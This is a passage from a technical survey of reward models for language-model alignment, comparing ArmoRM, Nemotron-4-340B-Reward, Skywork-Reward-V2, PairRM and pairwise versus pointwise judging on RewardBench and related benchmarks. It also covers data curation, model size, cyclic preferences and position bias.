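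The correction removes the link between score and length on average across one dataset. It may penalize useful detail when a prompt calls for a long answer, and it may leave some bias towards length on other kinds of prompt.

The gating network then chooses the weights. It takes the backbone's representation of the prompt and returns 19 weights, none negative, that add up to 1. The final score is the weighted sum of the corrected scores:

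R = g₁r′₁ + g₂r′₂ + … + g₁₉r′₁₉

The gating network takes only the prompt as input, so all answers to the same prompt get the same weights. It also adds little computation, because the backbone already processes the prompt before the answer.

In a made-up example with only two objectives, answer A scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety after correction, and answer B scores 0.5 and 0.9.

| Prompt | Weight on helpfulness | Weight on safety | Score of A | Score of B |
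|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problem | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Risky request | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.82 |

A scores higher than B when the weight on helpfulness is above two-thirds, and lower when it is below. Fixed weights would favour the same answer for both prompts. But an ordinary Bradley-Terry model also takes the prompt as input, so it could learn to favour safety more when a request is risky. The gating network's advantage is that people can see its weights.

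To train the gating network, the developers went back to choices between two answers. They used ten preference datasets with about a million pairs and a version of the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = log(1 + exp(−β × (R_chosen − R_rejected)))

The multiplier β started at 100 and changed during training. It is needed because ArmoRM's scores lie close together. Without it, a gap of 0.02 between two answers' scores would mean a 50.5% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer, compared with 88% when β is 100.

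ArmoRM still depends heavily on the single labels that its developers criticize. Its backbone and gating network were trained on choices between responses, and only the layer that produces the 19 scores was trained on ratings.

### Results on RewardBench in 2024

Both models scored very well on RewardBench when they came out in mid-2024. Wang and colleagues compared them with several other models, using the overall score that includes the older preference test sets.

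| Model | Size (parameters) | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 340 billion | 89.3 | 95.8 | 87.1 | 91.5 | 93.7 |
| ArmoRM | 8 billion | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 |
| Nvidia's model on Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 86.3 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 |
| Pairwise ranker on Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 85.7 | 98.3 | 65.8 | 89.7 | 94.7 |
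| GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Undisclosed | 84.2 | 95.3 | 74.3 | 87.2 | 86.9 |
| Bradley-Terry model that became ArmoRM's backbone | 8 billion | 83.6 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 |

ArmoRM scored 5.4 points higher overall than the Bradley-Terry model it was built from, and about 11 points higher on both Chat Hard and Reasoning. The added layers have about 6 million parameters, less than 0.1% of the total, so the backbone must have represented more about an answer's quality than its original single score showed.

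The added layers also learned from more data, so this result doesn't prove that 19 scores are better than one. That data included 80,000 pairs on mathematical reasoning and 50,000 on code, which could explain much of the gain in Reasoning. The developers didn't train a single-score version on the same extra data, so later controlled tests comparing several scores with one are better evidence.

The case for size is strongest on Chat Hard, where the model has to tell a good answer from a slightly better one. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward scored 10.3 points higher than ArmoRM there. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) points out that GPT-4 decided which answer was right for some of these prompts, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. ArmoRM was trained on a lot of such data, while Nemotron learned from human ratings, so the true gap may be larger.

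Nvidia's two models are a closer test of size, since both were trained on HelpSteer2. The larger one scored 6.8 points higher on Chat Hard and 3 points higher on Reasoning, but 1.3 points lower on Safety. Their base models also differ in more than size, so some of the gain may come from those other differences. ArmoRM, with 8 billion parameters, scored higher overall than the 70-billion-parameter model, so size wasn't decisive outside Chat Hard.

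*RM-Bench* (2024), which tests whether reward models detect subtle errors and whether style biases their scores, has similar results. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward averaged 69.5%, slightly below an 8-billion-parameter model called URM at 70.0%. On the hardest comparisons, Nemotron led URM by 56.1% to 53.0%, though it was only 6 points better than chance. Another 8-billion-parameter model, from the Chinese company Skywork, scored 46.6%, which is worse than chance.

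High scores on RewardBench also didn't guarantee that a model could recognize correct answers on other tests. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) measured how well reward models separate right answers from wrong ones on five tests of knowledge, maths, science, coding and following instructions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ArmoRM averaged 0.60, with 0.66 on maths and 0.54 on coding, far worse than its 97.3% for Reasoning on RewardBench would suggest.

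### Where the two models stand now

Newer models have overtaken both. Nvidia did so later in 2024 with a 70-billion-parameter model that combined regression with Bradley-Terry training. According to Nvidia's *New Reward Model Helps Improve LLM Alignment with Human Preferences*, it scored 94.1 on RewardBench, compared with 92.0 for the 340-billion-parameter model on the four main categories. Like the larger model, it learned only from HelpSteer2 data, so a better base model and training method more than made up for having one-fifth of the parameters.

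*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) lists another 70-billion-parameter model, from INF Tech, with a RewardBench score of 95.0. Scores are now so high that RewardBench can no longer distinguish between the best models, so Nvidia's researchers recommend harder tests such as RM-Bench instead.

On RewardBench 2, the INF Tech model scored 76.5. The highest score in Malik and colleagues' table is 84.1, for Skywork-Reward-V2, which has only 8 billion parameters. Large models still did well, with a 72-billion-parameter judge in second place and a 70-billion-parameter one in third. The table covers the top 21 models, down to a score of 72.5, and includes neither ArmoRM nor Nemotron-4-340B-Reward.

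Nvidia has also deprecated the free hosted version of its model, according to its page for *nemotron-4-340b-reward*. ArmoRM remains popular with researchers who want to study an open multi-objective model, and it was one of the five models in the 2026 comparison of bias.

### Looking inside ArmoRM

Wang and colleagues wanted ArmoRM to be accurate, but also to let people see why an answer scored well. They imagine an answer whose high score comes 40% from helpfulness and 60% from length. A developer who saw that breakdown could remove length's contribution to the score.

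ArmoRM does provide such a breakdown, but it doesn't explain the 19 scores themselves. A developer can see that an answer got 0.8 for helpfulness, but not what in the text led to that number. Some objectives are also general grades, such as UltraFeedback's overall score. If the gating network puts most of its weight on one of those, the breakdown explains very little.

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) introduces a software library for studying the internal workings of reward models and applies it to ArmoRM and an earlier Skywork model, which is the same size but returns one score. Each network has 32 layers with two components per layer. Every component adds to a running total, which the final layer turns into a score.

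Nadaf compared two ways to find which components matter. Attribution measures how much each component adds to the final score. Patching replaces a component's activity on the better answer with its activity on the worse answer, then measures how much the score changes. Patching is much slower, but it tests cause and effect.

Attribution and patching ranked the models' components differently. The rank correlation between the two methods averaged −0.26 for the Skywork model and −0.03 for ArmoRM, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In one comparison about helpfulness, attribution pointed to the last layers of the Skywork model, while patching pointed to the first. Nadaf tested only three pairs of answers per model, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, there is no sign that ArmoRM's separate scores make attribution a reliable guide to its inner workings.

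Another test was more favourable to ArmoRM. Nadaf identified the ten components that contributed most in each of four kinds of comparison: helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. In the Skywork model, the four sets were nearly the same, with overlaps of 0.82 to 1.00, where 1 means identical. In ArmoRM, the overlaps were only 0.43 to 0.67. ArmoRM's preference also tended to form earlier in the network, at a depth that varied more between pairs.

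Nadaf attributes these differences to ArmoRM's multi-objective design. But ArmoRM's developers froze the backbone before they trained on the ratings, so the ratings can't have changed what its components compute, only how the final layers use the results. The two models also differ in base model and training data, which could account for some of the contrast.

The breakdown may also miss some biases. In the library's bias probes, ArmoRM scored answers higher when they sounded more confident or had more formatting, while the Skywork model scored the plainer versions higher. Nadaf used only two pairs for each probe, so this is weak evidence of a real bias. But ArmoRM has no objective for confidence, so if it does reward a confident tone, the effect would be hidden in its scores for other qualities, such as helpfulness.

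Nadaf also looked for directions in each network's internal representations that correspond to six concepts, including helpfulness, verbosity and formality, then measured how closely they align with the direction that raises the reward. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, helpfulness scored 0.29 in the Skywork model and 0.08 in ArmoRM, where none of the six scored higher.

The comparison isn't quite fair to ArmoRM, though the result looks bad for a model meant to be interpretable. ArmoRM has no single direction that raises the reward, so the library uses the plain average of its 19 directions by default. That average ignores the gating network, and combining so many directions could weaken the link with any one concept. Analysing the 19 directions separately, which the library also supports, would better test whether the "helpfulness" score responds to helpfulness.

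## The case that training data matters more than design

Skywork-Reward-V2, the top model in the RewardBench 2 table, is an ordinary Bradley-Terry model that gives each answer one score, unlike either design described so far. Its largest version has only 8 billion parameters. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, credit its training data for its performance. Malik and colleagues found that the base model, the language model from which a reward model is trained, also makes a large difference. If both groups are right, much of the gap between PairRM, ArmoRM and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward may come from their training data and base models.

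### How Skywork chose its training data

Liu and colleagues suspected that open reward models had stopped improving because their preference data were narrow, labelled by machines or poorly checked. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or were trained on very similar data. The team collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million.

The selection had two stages. In the first, language models described each pair's task type, how objective and controversial the choice was, what a user would want from the answer, and how to judge that pair. A team of fewer than 20 people then checked some of the labels. They had to look up factual claims with a search engine and have a language model run any code.

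The team used these human-checked pairs to find where the reward model was weak. After each round of training, they tested the model on these pairs and pulled similar ones from the unchecked pool. They pulled eight for each pair the model got wrong. For each pair it got right with probability p, they pulled 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, which gives four at 60% and one at 95%. Language models labelled the new pairs, with similar human-checked pairs as examples in the prompt. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs.

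The second stage was automated. The team trained a separate reward model on only the human-checked pairs and used it to filter the remaining public data. A pair passed only if its label agreed with that model and with either the language models or the best reward model from the first stage.

The labelling models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and, by the end, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Skywork's small reward models therefore learned partly from the judgements of much larger models. A developer who uses this method still pays for large models, but during labelling instead of every time the reward model runs.

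### Small models against older, larger ones

The table compares Skywork-Reward-V2 with models from 2024. The last column shows each model's average score on seven benchmarks, including the original RewardBench and a set of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots.

| Model | Size (parameters) | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 on Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 61.3 | 74.4 | 70.9 |
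| Skywork-Reward-V2 on Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 64.3 | 76.3 | 72.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 on Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 68.3 | 78.7 | 75.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 on Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 74.7 | 81.1 | 77.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 on Qwen3 | 4 billion | 75.5 | 81.6 | 77.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 on Qwen3 | 8 billion | 78.2 | 82.6 | 79.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 on Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 84.1 | 92.8 | 85.8 |
| First Skywork model on Llama 3.1 (version 0.2) | 8 billion | 71.8 | 64.7 | 69.1 |
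| ArmoRM | 8 billion | 66.5 | 69.2 | 67.4 |
| Nvidia's later model on Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 76.7 | 72.2 | 71.6 |
| INF Tech's model on Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 76.5 | 75.4 | 73.8 |

The smallest Skywork model is close to PairRM in size, yet its average is 3.5 points higher than ArmoRM's. It also beats Nemotron-4-340B-Reward on RM-Bench, where Nemotron scores 69.5 with more than 500 times as many parameters. Nemotron scores slightly higher on that benchmark's hardest comparisons, 56.1 to 54.8. The 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork model beats INF Tech's 70-billion-parameter model on five of the seven benchmarks, but trails it by 8 points on RewardBench 2.

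The developers reported these figures themselves, but Malik and colleagues ran four of the models on RewardBench 2 and got scores within 0.2 points of the reported ones. Liu and colleagues also removed training examples that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt.

Newer base models could explain some of the gains, since Qwen3 came out after the Llama models used in 2024. Comparing the two Skywork models built on Llama 3.1 8B avoids this problem. Both return a single score, but the first averages 69.1 and the second 85.8. That difference of almost 17 points is about twice the gap between the smallest and largest Qwen3 versions. However, the second model had not only better data but also far more of it than the first, which was trained on about 80,000 pairs.

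### Changing the data but not the model

Liu and colleagues trained models on raw and curated versions of an early, 16-million-pair collection to separate the effect of data quality from that of quantity. Adding 12 million raw pairs didn't improve on the starting model. Adding curated pairs kept raising the scores, and about 290,000 of them were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the previous best open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

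Another experiment tested how carefully people need to label. The starting reward model averaged 71.0. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the average to 71.4. With written descriptions of each pair, it reached 72.1, and with search engines, language models and the full set of rules, 74.2. The annotators worked on three different subsets of the data, which alone could shift the result by up to 0.6 points, so the first gain could be noise, but the gain to 74.2 is too large to be. In a separate test, having language models filter the data without human examples added just 0.1 points.

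The most extensive comparison applied the same training recipe to each of 39 public datasets. Average scores ranged from 44.8 to 69.4. Pooling all the datasets gave 68.9, slightly below the best single dataset. However, the ten best datasets scored within about a point of each other, so choosing among good general datasets matters much less than avoiding poor or narrow ones.

The Bradley-Terry reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored only 63.6, although Nvidia's labellers rated the answers carefully. The dataset is small, and Bradley-Terry training uses only which answer was preferred, so the detailed ratings went unused. Careful labels don't guarantee a good general reward model if there are few of them or the training method uses little of the information in them.

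The best training data also depends on the test. Training on 100,000 votes from Chatbot Arena gave a poor average score of 61.7, but the best result of any public dataset on the benchmark built from Chatbot Arena votes. Skywork's annotators prioritized objective pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide. Liu and colleagues suspect that this helped because benchmarks also tend to use pairs with a clear winner. Their models might have a smaller advantage on questions of taste.

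Some evidence comes from the reverse comparison, which keeps the base the same and changes the design. Skywork's earlier 27-billion-parameter model, built on Gemma 2, averaged 71.2. Two models that other developers built from the Gemma family with modified training losses averaged 71.0 and 65.0. Liu and colleagues caution that this comparison covers only one family of models.

ArmoRM also scores about the same overall as the single-score model it was built on, averaging 67.4 across the seven benchmarks compared with 67.5. It scores higher on both versions of RewardBench but lower on the other five benchmarks, including a drop from 70.2 to 64.6 on one that covers 49 kinds of everyday task. If using several scores made reward models better in general, ArmoRM should have improved on more of these benchmarks.

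### The base model and the number of passes

Malik and colleagues trained 120 Bradley-Terry reward models to find out which choices matter. They used two sets of preference data, the 270,000 Tulu pairs judged by GPT-4o and the 80,000 Skywork pairs used to train the first Skywork models. The table gives RewardBench 2 scores for the best model from each combination. Tulu 3 is a family of open models built on Llama 3.1, and SFT marks the version given only the first stage of instruction tuning.

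| Base model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |
| Tulu 3 70B SFT | 66.2 | – | 72.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | – | – | 76.1 |

When trained on both datasets, reward models built on the three smaller base models differ by up to 5 points. Using both datasets instead of the Tulu data alone adds 3 to 10 points. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters within a family adds 3 to 4 points, and the reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct outscores the one built on Tulu 3 70B SFT. The team tried fewer training settings on the 70-billion-parameter models, so the table may understate the benefit of size.

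The base model's post-training also matters. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.8, while one built on the version without instruction tuning scored 64.9. The base model's skills seem to carry over to the reward model. Qwen models are good at maths, and the best reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B scored 71.6 in maths, higher than the 69.9 scored by the one built on Llama 3.1 70B.

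Malik and colleagues had their reward models rank answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. The reward models ranked answers from their own base model's family somewhat higher than other reward models did. This bias appeared whichever dataset the reward models were trained on, so better preference data may not remove it.

Models trained on the two datasets had different strengths. Tulu 3 8B SFT scored 93.7% on Focus, which tests whether an answer stays on the question, when trained on the Skywork data and 71.3% when trained on the Tulu data. On factual accuracy, the Tulu data led by 74.3% to 62.9%. These complementary strengths explain why combining the two datasets helped when pooling every public dataset did not.

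Developers usually make only one pass through the preference data, for fear that the model will memorize it. Malik and colleagues found that a second pass sometimes helps. With Tulu 3 8B SFT and the Tulu data, the scores after one, two and three passes were 60.0, 63.5 and 61.9. Qwen's scores barely changed, at 63.4, 63.7 and 62.2. At a much higher learning rate, which makes each training update larger, every extra pass lowered the score, which fell from 55.6 to 49.8 overall. Two runs with the same settings could differ by almost a point, so only the larger differences are meaningful, but those are as large as some of the gaps that researchers attribute to a new design.

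### Small models without reward training

Small language models judge answers poorly if they haven't been trained to do it. Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, tested 13 general-purpose models, with 270 million to 8 billion parameters, by prompting them to judge the answers to 1,313 prompts from RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25%. The models averaged 17.3% when rating each answer from 1 to 10, 19.7% when comparing answers in pairs, and 21.0% when ranking all four at once.

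One model with a billion parameters scored 1.7% when it compared pairs, far below what guessing would achieve. Scores that low suggest a problem other than bad judgement. The model probably often failed to give a usable verdict.

Wang and colleagues propose FLIP as an alternative to asking the model to judge answers. The model sees only the answer and guesses the prompt that produced it. If the guess is close to the real prompt, the answer gets a high reward. They reason that small models are better at writing plausible text than at evaluating it.

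FLIP measures closeness by the words that the two prompts share:

F1 = 2 × (shared words) / (words in the real prompt + words in the guess)

Suppose the real prompt is "What are the health benefits of green tea?" A good answer might lead the model to guess "Describe the health benefits of green tea." The prompts have eight and seven words and share six, so the reward is 12/15, or 0.8. An answer that is mostly about the history of tea might lead it to guess "Describe the history of tea in China." Only three words match, so the reward is 0.4.

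FLIP averaged 34.5%, but nearly all of its advantage came from Focus, where it scored 59.6%. Wrong answers in Focus address a different question, which is easy to detect from the guessed prompt. In the other three domains, FLIP averaged about 26%, barely better than chance. A wrong date or a calculation error usually doesn't change the guessed prompt. Wang and colleagues also excluded safety prompts, because a good refusal would not look like an answer to the request.

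They excluded trained reward models from the main comparison because those need preference labels, and FLIP is meant for developers who have none. But the Qwen3 models they tested come in the same sizes as Skywork's, and both teams report results for the same four domains:

| Qwen3 size (parameters) | Prompted to rate (%) | Prompted to compare pairs (%) | FLIP (%) | Skywork-Reward-V2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
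| 0.6 billion | 16.2 | 13.7 | 36.3 | 62.3 |
| 1.7 billion | 24.0 | 25.9 | 35.5 | 68.0 |
| 4 billion | 29.9 | 26.9 | 38.1 | 73.3 |
| 8 billion | 32.2 | 24.8 | 39.7 | 75.6 |

The smallest model scores 30 points higher with reward training than the largest one does when prompted to rate answers. The poor results of prompted small models are therefore not evidence against small reward models such as PairRM or TinyRM, which were trained on preferences. Very capable models need such training less. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 79.5 on the full RewardBench 2 when prompted as a judge.

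### Gains from size that remain

Larger models still do better when trained on the same data, so data can't be the whole explanation. All the Skywork-Reward-V2 models were trained on the same 26 million pairs, yet the average score of the Qwen3 versions rises from 70.9 for the smallest to 79.3 for the largest. The gain from each doubling in size shrinks from about 3 points among the smallest models to 1.5 between 4 and 8 billion parameters.

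Larger models improve most where judging is hard. Between the smallest and largest Qwen3 versions, accuracy on RM-Bench's hardest comparisons, where the worse answer has the more attractive style, rises from 54.8% to 70.1%. On factual accuracy in RewardBench 2, it rises from 58.2% to 79.8%. On a test of whether a model treats equally correct answers alike, such as "red" and "green" for a colour of the rainbow, the score rises from 34.0 to 72.9. The maths score improves by only 5 points. A small model with excellent data is still likely to miss subtle errors and to prefer one good answer to another without a reason, as PairRM does.

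Other studies differ on whether more data makes up for a smaller model. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) describes a system that learns several reward functions and weights them for each user. Its larger models generally predicted preferences better, but the gap narrowed as the training set grew. *MOSLIM* (2025) found that the advantage of larger reward models increased as the data became more complex.

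*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varied model size and the amount of data separately, training models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels. The same type of formula fit the results well at all three sizes, but this doesn't mean the models performed equally well.

The effect of size is also hard to separate from the choice of base model. Malik and colleagues expected their 70-billion-parameter reward models to do better because the underlying language models are stronger. Those models are stronger partly because they are larger, so crediting the base model also means partly crediting size. The Skywork results don't show how much a very large model would gain from the same data, since Liu and colleagues stopped at 8 billion parameters to save on training costs and keep the models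 practical to use.

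## Comparing two answers at once against scoring each alone

To show what a model gains from reading two answers together, researchers need two models that are otherwise alike. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) came close in *RLHF Workflow*, where they trained a pairwise ranker and a Bradley-Terry model, both from Llama 3 8B Instruct, on the same mixture of public preference datasets.

### Two models of the same size

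The Bradley-Terry model has the usual scoring layer and later became ArmoRM's backbone. The ranker kept the language model's original output layer. Its input contains the prompt and two answers, labelled A and B, and it learns to produce the letter of the better one. The chance that A is better is then

P(A over B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities that the model gives to each letter. If they are 0.6 and 0.2, the chance is 75%.

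| RewardBench category | Bradley-Terry model | Pairwise ranker | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 98.3 | −1.1 |
| Chat Hard | 65.1 | 65.8 | +0.7 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 89.7 | +1.9 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 94.7 | +8.3 |
| Overall, with the older test sets | 83.6 | 85.7 | +2.1 |

Reasoning accounts for about 1.8 of the 2.1 points. That category covers maths and code, where comparing two answers side by side may reveal the step at which they differ, so the model only has to decide which version of that step is right. The small gain on Chat Hard is harder for supporters of pairwise rankers to explain, because the answers to those prompts are also similar in quality.

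The two models were trained on the same data, but the ranker had a higher learning rate and a batch size of 128 instead of 512. Malik and colleagues found that training settings alone can shift a reward model's score by several points. Producing a letter is also closer to what a language model already does than producing a score, and Pan saw a similar benefit when her small encoders filled in a blank. Some of the 2.1 points may therefore not come from reading the answers together. Dong and colleagues considered the two models comparable except on reasoning and chose the Bradley-Terry model to rank answers in their own training runs.

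A comparison from image generation leaves fewer questions open. *ReinDriveGen* (2026), a paper on generating driving scenes, trained a pairwise and a pointwise model to pick the better of two pictures of a vehicle. Both used the same frozen image network. The pairwise model was right on 95% of test pairs and the pointwise model on 91%. That is a real advantage, though it may not carry over to text.

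### PairRanker against three pointwise rankers

Jiang and colleagues compared PairRanker with SummaReranker and two other pointwise rankers, SimCLS and MLM-Scoring. SimCLS encodes the prompt and the answer as separate vectors and scores the answer by how similar the vectors are. MLM-Scoring measures only how predictable an answer's words are, with no training in judging answers.

| Ranker | Average rank of its pick (1 is best) | Pick in ChatGPT's top three (%) | Correlation with ChatGPT's ranking |
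|---|---|---|---|
| PairRanker | 3.20 | 65.1 | 0.47 |
| SimCLS | 3.50 | 60.7 | 0.40 |
| SummaReranker | 3.66 | 57.5 | 0.41 |
| Random choice | 6.14 | 29.1 | 0.00 |
| MLM-Scoring | 7.00 | 21.5 | 0.00 |

SimCLS picked better answers than SummaReranker, even though only SummaReranker processes the prompt and answer together, so that can't be the only thing that matters. Their training losses also differ. SimCLS learns to rank the candidates, while SummaReranker learns to separate the best one from the rest. The fairest estimate of PairRanker's advantage is its lead over the better of the two, which is 0.3 of a rank among 11 answers.

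### Preferences that run in a circle

Pairwise rankers have another possible advantage, which is that they can represent preferences that no score can. Suppose three labellers compare three answers. One cares only about accuracy, one about clarity and one about tone, and they rate the answers like this:

| Labeller cares about | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3 | 2 | 1 |
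| Clarity | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Tone | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Preference data usually pool the choices of many people, and the pooled choices can run in a circle even if each person's choices are consistent. Suppose three labellers compare answers A, B and C. The first judges by accuracy and ranks them A, B, C; the second judges by clarity and ranks them C, A, B; and the third judges by tone and ranks them B, C, A. Two of the three labellers then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

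Suppose 67% of labellers prefer answer A to B, 67% prefer B to C, and 67% prefer C to A. A reward model that scores each answer alone cannot reproduce these preferences. If it scores A above B and B above C, it must also score A above C, which contradicts the majority. Any other ranking also gets at least one of the three pairs wrong. The Bradley-Terry model that best fits these votes gives all three answers the same score, so it predicts 50% for every pair instead of 67%.

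Scoring several qualities doesn't remove the problem. ArmoRM could in principle learn all nine ratings in the table, but it then adds them up with weights that are the same for every answer to the prompt. This gives each answer a single score, and ranking answers by a single score can't produce a cycle. PairRM can represent the cycle because its output for A and C doesn't have to follow from its outputs for the other two pairs.

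Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, showed that a model can represent cycles without reading two answers together. Their General Preference Model (GPM) processes each answer alone but turns it into a short list of numbers instead of one score. With two numbers per answer, (a₁, a₂) for A and (b₁, b₂) for B, the preference for A over B is

s(A over B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

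and the logistic function turns s into a probability. Swapping the answers only changes the sign, so the model can't have position bias.

This formula allows a cycle. If the answers are points on a circle with a radius of 1, the formula gives the sine of the angle from A to B, measured anticlockwise, so each answer beats those less than half a turn ahead of it. With A at 0°, B at 120° and C at 240°, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with s = 0.87, or a probability of about 70%. If the second number is fixed at 1 for every answer, the formula becomes a₁ − b₁, which is the Bradley-Terry model. The full GPM uses several such pairs of numbers and weights each pair according to the prompt, much as ArmoRM's gating network weights its objectives.

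Zhang and colleagues built four datasets of cyclic preferences from UltraFeedback's ratings. In one, instruction-following beats honesty, honesty beats helpfulness, and helpfulness beats instruction-following. The GPM predicted every choice correctly in all four, while a Bradley-Terry model predicted between 50% and 63% correctly. This shows that the GPM can learn cycles, but the researchers had built these cycles into the data.

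The researchers also trained both kinds of model on the same 80,000 Skywork pairs. The best GPM beat the Bradley-Terry model on RewardBench by 82.3 to 74.9 with a base model of 2 billion parameters, and by 91.9 to 90.6 with 8 billion. The GPM's ability to represent cyclic preferences can't explain these gains, because RewardBench compares a chosen answer with a rejected one, and a model that gives each answer a single score can get any such pair right. The extra numbers the GPM uses for each answer may simply make it easier to train. The comparison slightly favours the GPM because its results are the best from four list lengths.

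Training a policy with SPPO gave mixed results. After three rounds with the smaller reward models, the GPM's policy had a higher raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 (45.6% against 42.1%) but a lower length-controlled one (36.1% against 40.0%), and its answers were 17% longer. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the GPM with a training method similar to GRPO, and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) separates the cyclic part of preferences from the rest.

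### Are cycles preference or noise?

Whether this matters depends on how often real preferences form cycles, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Most of the recent measurements come from language models acting as judges. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) had two OpenAI models compare answers from sets of three chatbots. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 on UltraFeedback, and *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested newer judges on long answers to questions. The studies count cycles in slightly different ways, so their rates are only roughly comparable.

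| Judge | Source | Cases with a cycle (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Xu and colleagues | 4.0 to 8.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Xu and colleagues | 20.9 to 22.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | Tripathi and colleagues | 7.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | Tripathi and colleagues | 10.8 |
| GPT-4o | *LFQA-HP-1M* | 4.7 |
| Llama 4 | *LFQA-HP-1M* | 12.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | *LFQA-HP-1M* | 15.3 |

A judge that compared three answers in pairs and picked each winner at random would produce a cycle (such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A) 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. GPT-3.5 Turbo produces cycles at close to that rate.

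Stronger judges also tend to produce fewer cycles. GPT-4 Turbo produces far fewer than GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 70B produces fewer than the 8B version, and *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found fewer with GPT-4o than with Llama 3.1 8B. If the cycles reflected people's actual preferences, better judges should reproduce them. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4 Turbo's judgements over all the prompts, they found no cycle among the 20 chatbots they compared.

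*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) argues that cycles are not random noise, because they cluster. Judges compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents, and between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle. Cycles can be rare and still affect that many documents, because eight summaries make 56 sets of three. A cycle rate of 1%, spread evenly, would affect about 43% of documents. Stronger evidence of clustering comes from the worst document, where 30% of the sets formed a cycle. Coin flips would produce about the same rate, however, which suggests that the judge couldn't rank those summaries at all. The paper recommends using cycles to find documents on which a judge is unreliable. *ELSPR* (2025) also removes cyclic preferences from the data used to train judges.

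So the cycles in automatic judgements look mostly like error, and a pairwise ranker trained on an automatic judge's labels may learn the judge's mistakes. Psychologists have found intransitive choices in people, and pooled votes can cycle as in the example above, but researchers still lack a good dataset of cyclic human preferences between chatbot answers. Until one exists, the ability to represent cycles is a weak reason to choose a pairwise ranker.

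### Position bias and what swapping repairs

Position bias is one source of false cycles. To measure it, researchers run each pair in both orders and count how often the winner changes. Some benchmarks report position-consistent accuracy, which counts a pair as correct only if the judge picks the better answer both times. Under this measure, random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 32.3% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs.

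The usual fix for position bias is to average the results from the two orders. Suppose a ranker would score A above B by 0.5 in log-odds without the bias, but adds 0.8 to whichever answer comes first. With A first, A leads by 1.3, a 79% chance of being better. With B first, B leads by 0.3, or 57%, so each answer wins when it comes first. A's average lead over the two orders is (1.3 − 0.3) / 2 = 0.5, or 62%, which is the preference without the bias.

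Averaging the two orders fully removes the bonus for coming first only if that bonus is always the same. If it is larger for long answers, for example, some of it remains. Averaging also needs the margins, because with bare verdicts the two orders in this example would cancel out and leave a tie. Xu and colleagues found that with stronger judges, averaging the margins from both orders reduced the problem by 17% to 44% compared with picking one order at random. Even after averaging, GPT-4 Turbo produced a cycle in 4.0% to 8.5% of cases.

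Developers can also train against position bias. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) puts both orders of each pair in the same training batch and adds a penalty when the two judgements don't mirror each other. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a project at Meta, trained generative judges by reinforcement learning and rewarded a judge only when it was right in both orders. The JudgeBench score of its 8-billion-parameter judge rose from 32.3% to 42.0%, although training in how to reason about answers also contributed to the gain.

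### Pairwise and pointwise judging in generative models

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a pointwise judge on the same 22,000 pairs. It reads one answer, reasons about it and gives a score from 0 to 10. The training data contain no scores, so the judge earns a reward whenever it scores the better answer of a pair higher than the worse one. Comparing it with the pairwise judge comes close to isolating the effect of how many answers a judge reads at once.

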